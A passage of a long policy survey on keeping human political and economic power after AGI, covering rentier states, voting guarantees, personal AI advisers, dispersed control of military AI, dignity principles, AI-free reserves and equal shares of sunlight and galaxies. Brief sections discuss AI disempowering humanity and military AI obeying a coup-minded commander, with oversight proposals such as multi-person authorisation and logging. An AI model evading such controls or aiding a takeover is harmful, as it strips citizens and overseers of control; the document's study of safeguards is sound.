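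The argument fits some historical cases better than others. The Soviet Union needed vast numbers of workers and soldiers and gave them schools and clinics, but no real vote. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians were poor and lived off the land. So a state that needs people's work has a good reason to keep them productive, but a weaker reason to let them choose the government. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions another premise, that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. Where institutions don't, citizens have less influence to lose but also fewer ways to defend it.

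### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state. Under one definition reviewed in Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, a rentier state's money comes from abroad and goes straight to the government, and only a few people help to produce it. Better schools bring such a government almost no extra revenue, so it has little financial incentive to improve them. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that incentive further, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries.

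They treat the source of a state's revenue as a warning sign. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. But deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but these figures, from *The Intelligence Curse*, contradict this for Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences between oil states by the threat of revolt, which led some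 rulers to win support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would sway a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

Omanis got good clinics but no power to remove the sultan. A guaranteed income could likewise leave people well looked after by a government they cannot change.

Norway is an encouraging case because it remained democratic after finding oil in the 1960s. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Even an established democracy can fail, however. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled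 its democracy, and oil revenue helped pay for their support.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil income that foreign companies had kept. In their account, oil makes it harder for an autocracy to become democratic. If they are right, AI revenue is a greater threat to people who already live under autocrats than to people in democracies such as Norway.

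One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. Norway also got about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needed its citizens to work. No country has yet had a windfall that replaced its workers and soldiers as well as their taxes.

### Three different guarantees

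A promise that humans will keep their political power can refer to a right to vote, influence, or a veto. Citizens have a right to vote if the state counts each person's ballot, influence if the government acts differently because of how they voted, and a veto if the government cannot do certain things without their consent.

Suppose the woman who receives 5,000 dollars a month votes for a party that promises 6,000, and the party wins. Three AI companies, which pay 80% of the state's revenue, tell the new government they will move abroad if it raises their taxes. The payment stays at 5,000, so her vote has no effect on her income. If citizens had a veto over cuts, the government could not lower the payment to 4,000 to please the companies, but the payment still would not rise.

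*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts its loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it. People could still hold formal authority after losing both. The scale doesn't measure how influence is divided, so a society where everyone has some could get the same score as one where a few people have it all.

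The right to vote is the easiest of the three to write into law. Move to Amend, an American group that campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, insists in its *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such rights belong only to human persons. This would prevent a scenario described in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which robots become legal persons and dilute human votes by outnumbering human voters. But the group's statement only sets out a principle, and a human-only electorate could still be as powerless as the woman in the example.

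A rule that only humans can vote could be permanent, or it could expire unless renewed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that major new laws should expire after, say, 20 years unless legislators renew them. It favours temporary rules on AI rights in particular, because nobody yet knows what those rules should be. But if a human-only electorate expired on that schedule, humans would have to win its renewal when they had much less bargaining power. New Zealand's Māori seats, by contrast, last until Parliament repeals them.

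Proposals for a veto are less developed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls for constitutional limits on what governments may delegate to AI, and accepts that these would cause permanent inefficiency. Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, has sketched a constitution for humans and AIs, and the AI 2040 plan of July 2026 would divide government between humans and AIs. The simplest designs would be a chamber that only humans elect, or a rule that constitutional changes need a majority in a human referendum, but neither seems to have been developed beyond a sketch.

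A chamber would be easier to bribe than the voters in a referendum because it has fewer people. Suppose a chamber of 100 humans can block any cut to the guaranteed income, and an AI company makes a profit of 10 trillion dollars a year. The company could offer 51 members a billion dollars each for about half a percent of one year's profit. In a referendum with 100 million voters, it would need about 50 million votes, and the same money would give each of those voters only about 1,000 dollars. A secret ballot would also prevent the company from checking how they voted, though it could still spend the money on persuading them.

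A veto only stops the government from acting, even if nobody can buy it. It would not help if companies moved abroad or officials stopped enforcing a law.

### An AI adviser for every citizen

Several writers hope that AI itself could preserve people's influence. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, published in May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes giving every person a capable AI representative loyal to them. It would invest their money and warn them if, for example, voters were about to lose control of a democracy. He thinks this would mostly solve the problem if people got these representatives before they lost their power.

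An AI adviser that secretly served its developer would be worse than no adviser, so Greenblatt would require AI companies to let other firms retrain their models and compete to offer the most loyal version. His proposal is only a sketch, since he spent about an hour and a half on the post.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which AI systems would alert people to proposed laws that affect them. The woman's adviser might notice a clause deep in a budget bill that would make her payment grow one percentage point more slowly than the economy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a bolder version, a proxy that learns a citizen's views and votes for her on every issue in real time. Its proponents warn that it could erode people's democratic instincts. If nearly everyone stopped checking how their proxies voted, turnout could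 be 100% while hardly anyone took part in politics.

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that states and companies will have AI representatives too. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but its members are human and she might outwit them. In future, her cheap model might face one that runs on far more computing power. A company's AI systems also share its goals and can easily coordinate, while those of a million citizens have different goals. Kulveit thinks personal AIs would help a little, but people would also need a state whose institutions deliberately preserve their power.

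Nobody knows how much a gap in ability would matter in such negotiations. Kulveit's research group began testing this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but cut nearly all of the work for lack of money. One more hopeful commenter argued that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a harder objection, asking what an unemployed labourer's adviser is supposed to do if the labourer has nothing to bargain with. The adviser could explain exactly how he was losing power but could not prevent it. The government might also require every adviser to obey the law first, and then change the law. Advisers would therefore be most useful to people who still had something to bargain with, such as shares or a veto.

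*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies with members drawn by lot. This could reduce the advantage of rich campaigners, because members would not have to win an election. It would still matter who supplied the AI systems that advised the members, and whether the government acted on their decisions.

### Dividing control of armed AI

None of this helps if a government that loses an election can use force to stay in power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI systems might not refuse such orders. An AI system that always obeyed its commander would be catastrophic if the commander wanted a coup.

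In 2025, Forethought proposed that governments buy military AI from several companies and that several branches of government oversee it. The 2026 post adds limits on how much autonomous force one person may command and a requirement that several people authorise its use. Governments would also log what their AI systems do and automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. Legislators and judges would need capable AI of their own to make sense of the reports.

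Having several suppliers would do little good if one general could command all their drones. Limiting how many drones each person can command would come closer to replacing the check provided by soldiers who could refuse orders. If ten officers each controlled a tenth of the drones, a plotter who wanted most of the drones would need at least six officers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot. But a government at war would be tempted to lift the limit and might not restore it afterwards.

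These are mostly ideas for laws rather than drafts, but legislators could act on some of them now. In the United States, a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and officials could rescind it at any time. Congress could put stronger rules into its annual defence bill. Forethought notes that safeguards can slow the use of AI, and prefers those that would not leave a democracy much weaker than its rivals. It also suggests drafting new constitutions for governments that have to work at machine speed, but calls this speculative and offers no design.

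### Whether law and habit would be enough

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that humans in general would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if AI systems reliably do what people want, those who formally control a state will keep control of it. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether a policy would disempower them, and the leading countries and companies are few enough to coordinate. He also argues that the process would be slow enough for people to respond as problems emerged. He guesses that all humans losing power despite such AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

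But Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens and that a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up holding power. For the woman who lives on a monthly payment, the loss would be nearly the same.

A better reason for hope is that no democracy has tried to take the vote away from pensioners on the grounds that it no longer needs their labour. Courts can also uphold promises after the beneficiaries have lost the bargaining power that secured them, as happened for the Creek Nation after 188 years. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* predicts that law will be a key means of keeping people involved in important decisions when competition favours replacing them.

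However, habit may preserve the formalities of power better than power itself. Several European monarchies have survived long after their kings stopped leading armies and choosing governments. The kings kept their palaces and titles, and ministers still bring them laws to sign, but a king who refused to sign would probably lose the right to be asked. Human voters could similarly keep their elections but lose their influence over government.

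The Intelligence Curse concludes that institutions alone would not be a stable safeguard. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that states need their citizens for longer. This would give voters more time to win protections while they still have leverage, but companies would have to keep choosing such tools even when full automation was cheaper.

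### How voters could lose influence without noticing

If a legislature abolished the vote, or a commander with enough armed AI ignored an election result, everyone would notice. Voters' influence is harder to protect because they can lose it without anyone deciding to take it away. Each year, officials could give a little more weight to the advice of AI systems and the wishes of the largest taxpayers, while elections still took place on time and the losers left office.

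A loss of political influence is difficult to see even now. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with opinion polls. The wishes of average citizens had almost no effect once the researchers accounted for those of rich people and organised interest groups. Other researchers dispute how small the effect is. But average citizens still often got the policies they wanted, because rich people usually wanted the same ones. After AGI, a government that kept people comfortable for its own reasons could similarly look like one that was following their wishes.

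AI could also make it harder for people to understand what their government is doing. According to Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar worries that this would compound the loss of economic power, which already makes people less able to resist.

Citizens who did notice would have weak remedies. A court can order the government to hold an election but can hardly order ministers to care about the result. Strikes would no longer work, and voting the government out would not help if its successor depended on the same companies. A new law could restore a lost right to vote within weeks, but restoring influence would take much longer because people would need new leverage and officials who could govern without the systems that had replaced them.

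*Policy myopia* argues that the loss would be irreversible by the time it became visible, while Davidson expects it to be slow enough to give people time. Which of them is right depends largely on whether anyone can measure influence early enough. Counting how often a majority of voters prevails against the companies that fund the state would be a much better measure than overall satisfaction with the government. There might be only a few such disputes a year, though, so it could take a decade to tell a real decline from bad luck.

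## Lists of rights and territory without AI, May 2025 to February 2026

If voters can lose their influence without noticing, they may want protections that hold no matter who runs the government. In 2025 and early 2026, writers sketched two possible protections: a short list of rights that belong to every person, and a territory where people can live without AI and make their own rules.

### Twelve principles for human dignity

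The "Principles for Human Dignity in the Age of AI" began at a workshop in May 2025, where the researcher David Dalrymple proposed protecting a simple set of rights. Participants worked out the ideas in a session there, and Cotton-Barratt later prompted the AI model Claude, which wrote much of the text. He published it that December in *Human Dignity* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025). He wasn't convinced that the text was ready to be a manifesto, so he presented it as a document from the future and reviewed it.

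Five of the twelve principles forbid altering someone's body or mind without consent, deceiving them through AI, spying on their thoughts or taking their personal property. Four more would give everyone medical care, education, human company and enough resources to flourish. The other three cover choices that have real effects, a say in how much technology to live with, and traditional liberties such as free speech and movement.

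The list omits the rights to vote, to own part of the automated economy, and to have children. Cotton-Barratt wonders whether the last omission is deliberate, since unlimited population growth would eventually use up the resources that other principles guarantee.

The property principle covers possessions that "form an extension of self", including belongings, digital assets and creative works. It clearly protects a person's clothes, but Cotton-Barratt asks whether it would also protect everything a trillionaire owns, even from taxation. If it did, governments might be unable to pay for the material security that another principle guarantees. On a narrow reading, it would protect the clothes and photographs of the woman with the monthly payment, but nothing that earns her a living.

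The principle of meaningful choice requires that people's decisions about their own lives really shape what happens. Suppose the woman opens a café, and the AI system that manages her town quietly sends her enough customers to keep her happy. She seems to have succeeded, but she would have the same customers if her coffee were terrible. A court would struggle to tell this from good town planning. Cotton-Barratt thinks the principle works better as a guide than as a firm rule.

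The last principle, technological self-determination, lets every person and community choose anything from going back to older technology to radical enhancement. These choices can conflict. If a village bans AI and a resident with cancer wants an AI doctor, one of them has to give way. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may choose what they like, but that some choices will mean leaving their community. This works much better for people who have somewhere else to go. He finds it uncomfortable but possibly the best solution available.

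He also says that autocratic governments might not accept the traditional liberties, and that a ban on deception by AI might even stop it from playing poker. His more serious concern is that if one interest group took over the systems that protect people from falsehoods, there might be no good way to escape its influence.

### What an early agreement could achieve

Cotton-Barratt still finds the approach promising, because minimum rights could become very cheap to uphold and people could decide later what to do with the universe. People who disagree about that larger question might accept the same minimum. The claim about cost is plausible for medicine and education but weaker for meaningful choice, because the people who run the town would have to give up some control as well as money.

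His main reason for acting early is that a guarantee could help people cooperate before AGI arrives. If these rights matter, future people might recognise that and protect them without a prior agreement, but people competing now can only be reassured by a guarantee that already exists.

In an example with invented numbers, two countries are racing to build AGI. Winning is worth 100 to each and losing is worth 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts corners, there is a 15% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, but without a disaster its chance of winning rises to 70%. On average, being careful is worth 50 to that country and cutting corners is worth 59.5 (0.85 × 0.70 × 100), so it cuts corners.

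Now suppose both countries guarantee the loser a decent life, worth 60. Being careful is then worth 80 and cutting corners 74.8, so a country does better to be careful. But if it thinks there is less than about a 65% chance that the winner will keep its word, cutting corners is still better.

To make the principles believable, Cotton-Barratt imagines more discussion, then an open letter, then declarations by governments and AI companies, and finally laws and rules built into AI models. Human rights law developed in a similar order, with binding treaties following the Universal Declaration. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties. About 80% have ratified four or more. But the treaty on civil and political rights took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, and some governments that ratified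 it still jail their critics.

### A galaxy where nobody may build AGI

People who don't trust anyone to keep such promises might prefer to leave. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by a user called kh, is for people who would let an AI such as Claude improve itself and then govern forever. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) They should, kh argues, make sure that every human alive today can move to a galaxy where nobody may ever build AGI. Settlers would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adapted to work without the people who stayed behind.

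Nothing outside could affect this galaxy, and its inhabitants probably couldn't even see what happened elsewhere. The expansion of the universe might isolate it, because galaxies that are far enough apart separate too fast for light from one ever to reach the other. The settlers would stay frozen until they were that far from all other intelligent activity. A neighbouring galaxy such as Andromeda would be unsuitable, because gravity holds it close to ours.

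One AI would have to accompany the residents to enforce the ban. It could otherwise stay out of human life, but it would probably have to remain more capable than the residents forever. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) had imagined a similar "gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as necessary to prevent a rival superintelligence. He expected it to halt technological progress permanently.

By contrast, kh would like humans to become far more intelligent if they do it slowly and carefully, and concedes that it may be impossible to write a ban in advance that allows this. The enforcer would therefore have to interpret the ban. If people gradually added implants that did more and more of their thinking, the enforcer would decide when a person had become a forbidden AI, which is a lot of power for a system that is supposed to stay out of human life.

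Nobody may manipulate people into going or staying. Before asking people which they want, kh would minimize AI's influence on their thinking and undo any earlier manipulation. Ideally, one would ask each person as they were before AGI. The nearest practical equivalent might be to record people's wishes now, like instructions for medical care in old age. But someone who has lived with AI for ten years may have changed their mind for good reasons, and it would be wrong to hold them to the old answer.

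The ban could also last only 100 or 1,000 years. Humans could then think about AI for longer before accepting it, and the definition of AI would not have to make sense for ever. People who want both lives could split into two copies, one of which would leave. In other variants, AIs would supply textbooks, make death largely optional or protect a democratic system, although kh asks what they should do if the residents want to change that system. Each service would change human life in ways that people would need time to consider.

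A single galaxy is a small request if, as kh estimates, about ten are reachable for each person alive. The post calls it a massive failure if anyone ends up with less than a thousandth of an equal share of everything within reach. On kh's estimate, that minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy, so a hundred people could pool theirs to have one galaxy between them.

The author, kh, does not expect any of this to happen. kh puts the chance that people will get to keep even shares of this size at less than 1%, because AI companies will probably create alien minds that disempower humanity. Starting a self-improving AI with the AGI-free galaxy as its goal would hardly improve the odds. The proposal is partly meant to show optimists that they are assuming the AI they trust would protect something fragile and human for trillions of years, which is much harder than behaving well in familiar situations.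 Anyone who doubts that an AI could do this has a reason not to start one, and kh would rather ban AI and let humans develop together.

Another objection, from one commenter, was that humanity would lose its unity if people could sort themselves into a million or a billion galaxies by how much AI they wanted. The commenter wanted to shield people who disliked AI from it without isolating them from other humans. A single shared galaxy would avoid the worst of this, but a family might still have to separate forever if one member wanted AI and another did not.

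### Human zones on Earth

Tegmark describes a less remote version, in which superintelligent AIs agree to respect private property and groups of humans create zones where nobody may sell land to non-humans. The zones also ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence. Life there is much like today's, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases. The AIs are vastly richer, but this hardly affects people in the zones because the two economies are mostly separate.

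He also explains how the zones could disappear without an invasion. Residents could campaign to allow land sales, perhaps persuaded by the AIs. Even someone who hates technology might sell land to save a sick child. If birth rates stayed low, humans could die out within a few thousand years even if no one took their land. Like Hanson's critics, he doubts that the machines would respect human property.

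*Sanctuary for Humans*, another forum post, proposes reserving the Earth or the whole Solar System exclusively for humans, for ever. It argues that people cannot think clearly about the future while their own survival is at stake. If digital minds could live much better lives than biological humans, few people would admit it if they expected those minds to replace them. A safe home would make it easier to judge the question fairly. The post estimates that the sanctuary would use one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴), so even someone who thought it a complete waste would lose almost nothing.

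That figure is misleading for the first few decades, though it may be right in the long run. Just after AGI, whoever controls the machines will have only Earth's mines, power stations and factories, not a septillion star systems, and a reserve on Earth could slow everything else down. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that an impatient superintelligence might find it most efficient to turn the biosphere into computing hardware. Keeping a reserve on Earth would therefore mean giving up the most when the promise was new.

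Earth is also exposed to what happens outside the reserve. People use about 20 terawatts of energy today. If machines used nuclear power to double that every year, they would release about 20,000 terawatts of heat after ten years, roughly a sixth as much as the planet absorbs from the Sun. On a simple calculation, this would warm the Earth by around ten degrees, even if no machine crossed the border. Machines in space could also block sunlight. A treaty for a reserve would need to limit heat, pollution and shade as well as set borders.

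A sealed galaxy would be free of such neighbours, and the rest of civilisation would lose very little by giving it up. But the journey would take billions of years, and until it ended the sleeping settlers would depend completely on whoever carried them. They would not find out if the ship never left. Once they arrived, outsiders could neither attack nor help them. People alive today could see whether a reserve on Earth existed before they relied on it, which is a great advantage.

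### Who would defend it

People who give up AI lose the means to defend themselves against anyone who has it. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island live undisturbed because India's navy keeps others away, and an AI-free territory would need a similar protector. The protector could be a state, a group of states or an AI, but it would have to be stronger than the residents and stay willing to help them even though they offered little in return.

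A protector of an AI-free territory also has to police the people inside. Building an advanced AI might eventually take only a small workshop, so the protector would need to watch every factory and computer and understand whatever the residents invented. If the residents improved their minds over thousands of years, the protector would have to improve too. The residents could not check its work, because anything capable of checking it would probably break the ban. Later proposals for a "nightwatchman" AI, which would police a short list of grave violations in every space settlement, have the same difficulty.

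Territory on Earth would be safer with several rival protectors than with one. Åland benefits because Finland would anger Sweden by breaking its promise. If three powers guaranteed a reserve and each gained by exposing the others, at least two of them would have to cooperate in a violation or ignore it. They might still agree to divide the land among themselves, as rival powers have often done with weaker countries.

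### Abuse inside the border

The galaxy's protector would stop people only from building AGI. kh proposes that nobody intervene even if the residents became fascist, tortured people on a vast scale or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease. An enforcer that could find a hidden data centre would almost certainly notice a prison camp too, but under the proposal it would do nothing about it.

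A serious reason for such strictness is that outsiders who are allowed to enter to stop cruelty have to decide what counts as cruelty, and they could use the exception to take over. China, for example, defended its 2020 security law for Hong Kong as a way to restore order. But strict non-intervention gives the most protection to whoever holds power inside the territory, who may be a small minority.

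A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* made a similar point about giving each person a private share of the universe. If 0.1% of people want to do something that 95% strongly oppose, such as torturing digital copies of a politician they hate, they could still do it in their own share. Another commenter replied that some general laws seem appropriate. Tegmark had described such a system in a scenario where an AI rules the Earth and divides it into sectors. No one may harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add its own rules. Someone who breaks a local rule chooses between the punishment and permanent banishment.

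In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality. They can go to prison, or they can leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. A right to leave prevents the worst outcome but still lets a community impose heavy losses on people who disobey it. That is still much better than having no way out. A ban on killing, torture and slavery, together with a guaranteed exit, would probably remove most of the danger while reducing self-government only modestly. The ban could still apply in a galaxy cut off by cosmic expansion, but people there would be unable to leave.

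### Children who did not choose

The proposal for a galaxy lets people alive now choose whether to go, but their descendants would be born there without a choice. With ordinary lifespans, everyone who chose to go would be dead after a little over a century. A ban of 1,000 years would bind about forty generations. Justice Douglas's objection in the Amish school case applies more strongly here, because Amish children can at least move to the next town.

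A reserve on Earth could teach every child about the world outside and let each of them leave at 18, with enough money to start again. Some communities would object that this teaching undermines their way of life. They would be partly right, because some children who learn about the option to leave will be drawn to it. Banning outside ideas would protect the community, but it would make the choice to leave meaningless because children wouldn't know what they were choosing between.

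Children born later in the AI world would also have no choice if only people alive at the time of AGI could choose a life without it. A reserve that is fair to later generations therefore needs to let people join as well as leave, and to have enough land for those who join.

### What could happen to a territory

The protector could break the promise most easily, because it already has the necessary force. A legislature could also repeal the law that created the reserve, or the residents could vote to sell the land. Everyone would notice machines arriving to dig a mine, but they might not notice if someone changed the protector's instructions, and people in a sealed galaxy could not check with anyone else.

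Residents without AI could protest or sue, but they would mostly need outsiders to act for them. Even if its border stays intact, a reserve can also lose its value through heat from outside, a tax on the land or the departure of its young people. A government can return a title deed in a day, but restoring a landscape after mining might take centuries, and the community that lived there may have scattered.

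### Opting out without moving away

Most people who dislike AI would probably not want to leave their friends to live on a reserve. An opt-out right would let them stay where they live, but other people would have to provide services without AI. If the woman with the monthly payment could claim it only by talking to an AI system, refusing to use AI would cost her 5,000 dollars a month.

People can't avoid some AI systems on their own, such as one that runs a city's streets. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that communities should have the power to change or shut down AI systems that shape their lives. This would help the woman if her neighbours agreed with her, but they could also outvote her, because it is a right to take part in a decision. If she won, any neighbours who liked the system would lose it.

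Services without AI would be affordable at first, but their quality would be harder to maintain. Suppose 1% of a country of 50 million people want human doctors. At one doctor for every 500 people, they would need only 1,000. But if one person in 50,000 needs a certain operation each year, human surgeons would perform it only ten times a year nationwide. They would have little practice and few people to learn from. Patients might then stop using human surgeons even though nobody had restricted their right to do so.

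This is how an opt-out right is most likely to fail. A legislature could repeal it openly, but companies and public offices could also weaken it by closing staffed counters one by one, each for a sensible reason. The woman would notice every closure that affected her, but she might not realise how few alternatives were left. She could sue if the law named the services that had to remain, or move to another provider while one existed. People who refuse AI would probably be too few to win an election over the issue, but accommodating a small group also costs little, as it has with the Amish.

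The right would be easy to restore in law, and a city could reopen a payment office within weeks, but it could not quickly replace a profession whose last teachers had retired. A serious guarantee would therefore include paying some people to keep practising medicine, teaching and other essential skills without AI, even when few customers wanted their services.

Opting out at home avoids the two worst problems of a separate territory. The police can still protect a child from a violent parent, and a child who grows up among people who use AI can start using it later. But the person who opts out has to live beside people with far more capable help. She may sign a lease her landlord's AI drafted and lose a dispute over a clause she never noticed. The law could give her a simple standard lease that nobody may change, but it would need similar protection for every other contract she could not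 avoid.

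## Equal shares of the Sun and the galaxies, first half of 2026

A human reserve on Earth, or even one galaxy without AGI, would take up a tiny fraction of what a spacefaring civilisation could reach. In the first half of 2026, several writers worked out what each person would get if the rest were divided equally, and what that share might sell for. They disagreed about whether anyone could own such a share.

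### A slice of sunlight

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If nine billion people shared that equally, each would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly two thousand times the power all of humanity uses today. Solar panels that caught one person's share at Earth's distance from the Sun would cover an area about the size of Africa.

Nobody could use that much at home, so a LessWrong post sketched a way to rent it out. Everyone could collect sunlight up to their share for free, but a company that collected more would have to rent other people's shares. Owners would set their prices in a central register, and a state would match the company with the cheapest share still available. In the post's example, the company gets an emailed bill for 283 dollars, due within 30 days, and the money goes to the owner.

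The income would probably come late. If companies collected 1% of the Sun's light, 99 of every 100 owners would have no tenant and could only attract one by undercutting the others, so the rent would fall to almost nothing. It would rise once companies wanted nearly all the light. That would take about 320 years if energy use grew by 10% a year, and 44 years even if it doubled every year. The woman with the monthly payment would need something else to live on until then.

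A minimum rent would pay her sooner, but it would discourage the first companies. The post raises this concern too, because a company that collected 1% of the unused light would make whatever it sold extremely cheap. The earlier *Geogism … In Space!* (Harsimony, 2022) even suggested subsidising the collection of starlight, since uncollected light escapes into space. That plan would tax the extraction of other resources and pay everyone a dividend, which would have the same weakness as Alaska's.

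Harsimony also thought it might be too hard to check who was collecting solar energy, but the LessWrong post argues that panels are difficult to hide. The post is probably right about large users, because anyone who exceeded their free share would need panels the size of a continent.

All the sunlight that reaches Earth equals between four and five people's shares, so a law could reserve it for the planet while barely reducing anyone's share. The scheme doesn't do this by itself. The post suggests heavy fees for blocking an inhabited planet's light, but a flat ban would be safer, because a rich enough company could pay the fees.

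According to the post, some employers would also hire only people willing to rent them their sunlight cheaply. Requiring owners to rent to an anonymous next bidder could prevent this. One reader preferred to let people assign their sunlight directly to projects such as settling Mars. That would give them some say over what gets built as well as an income, though the reader admitted it would lose many of the advantages of a market.

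### How many galaxies are within reach

The usual estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or 2.5 for each of the eight billion people alive. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that space is expanding ever faster, so a ship or signal that leaves now can never reach anything currently more than about 16.5 billion light years away.

A sphere of that radius has the volume of about 1.9 × 10¹³ cubes measuring a million light years on each side. Astronomers estimate 0.0009 galaxies per cube, which gives about 17 billion galaxies in the sphere. Ord calculates 17.5 billion and rounds it to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

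Much larger counts usually cover all the galaxies in the observable universe, not just those we can reach. Ord's method gives a total of about 400 billion. Centauri Dreams' *Cosmology* (2016) recounts that Hubble images from the 1990s suggested 100 to 200 billion, until a team led by Christopher Conselice concluded that most galaxies had gone unseen. The team's total was about two trillion, but it counted distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and many have since merged. Estimates also depend on how many small, faint galaxies are included, which could explain why kh, who proposed the AGI-free galaxy, assumed about ten per person.

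The number also depends heavily on the ships' speed, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Ships averaging half the speed of light could reach an eighth as many galaxies, or about one for every three people. At a tenth of the speed of light, there would be one for every 400 people. Even at the speed of light, only about two billion galaxies are close enough for owners to come home or send a message back. All these figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

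Giving each person two or three particular galaxies would be unequal, since some galaxies are much larger or closer than others. Even at the speed of light, reaching the nearer half would take 30 billion years. Giving everyone the same fraction of the whole would be fairer, but the owners would then have to agree on what to do with it.

### What a galaxy might cost

If people could buy stars, the division would probably follow wealth instead. *If the stars were given out today* calculates this division using an estimate of 450 trillion dollars for the world's wealth. Each dollar would buy 4.4 million of the reachable stars. The 40% of people with less than 10,000 dollars would average about three billion stars each, and millionaires would average nearly eight trillion. An equal division would give everyone 250 billion.

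The gap matters more if civilisation never leaves the Milky Way, which has about 100 billion stars. Dividing them in proportion to wealth would give people one star for every 4,500 dollars they own. People with less than 10,000 dollars would get an average of 0.16 stars, compared with 12.5 under an equal division, and Elon Musk would get about 100 million. The woman with the monthly payment owns nothing, so a division by wealth would give her nothing whether or not civilisation leaves the Milky Way.

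In what he called a weakly held guess, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa estimated that an average galaxy would sell at auction for whatever 250 to 25,000 dollars invested in the stock market today had grown to by then. If the world's wealth and the investment both grew a millionfold before the auction, a galaxy at the top of the range would cost 25 billion dollars.

Buyers' wealth sets the upper limit on the price of a galaxy. The world's assets are worth about 500 trillion dollars, so if buyers spent the equivalent of all of it on 20 billion galaxies, each would cost 25,000 dollars. If they could spend only the roughly 260 trillion that is readily investable, each would cost 13,000 dollars.

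Kwa's lower limit on the price comes from politics. If a few people bought all the galaxies for less than 1% of the world's assets, or $250 per galaxy, whoever held power a thousand years later would see how little they had paid and declare the auction unfair. The new rulers could cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' space probes. Between the lower and upper limits, the price depends on how much people care about the distant future. Some would value a galaxy ten billion light years away almost as much as a nearby one, while people living traditional lives might want neither.

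The 1% threshold is a guess, but the reasoning is sensible. Russia's government began to dismantle the oil company Yukos in 2003, eight years after its owners had bought it very cheaply, and many Russians thought the owners deserved it. The main owner had also been funding opposition parties. However, a risk of cancellation would make buyers offer less, so galaxies could sell for under 250 dollars if nobody trusted the titles. Kwa's lower limit makes more sense as the minimum price of a secure title.

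Kwa concedes that the estimate fails if most people can't invest in assets that grow as fast as the world average. Several commenters expected this to happen. One argued that capital earns profits today because production requires it, and that its owners would lose this bargaining power once machines could build almost anything from raw materials. The price would be higher if buyers only wanted galaxies they could return from. With two billion such galaxies, the upper limit on the price rises to 250,000 dollars.

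Even if Kwa is right, galaxies would be cheap only for people who own shares before the boom. Someone who started saving after the boom, from a payment of 5,000 dollars a month, would face a price of perhaps 25 billion dollars. Giving everyone an equal share of the galaxies would solve this, though poor owners might soon sell theirs. In July, the AI 2040 plan proposed rules on auctions, resale and gradual release to address this problem.

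### What space law allows

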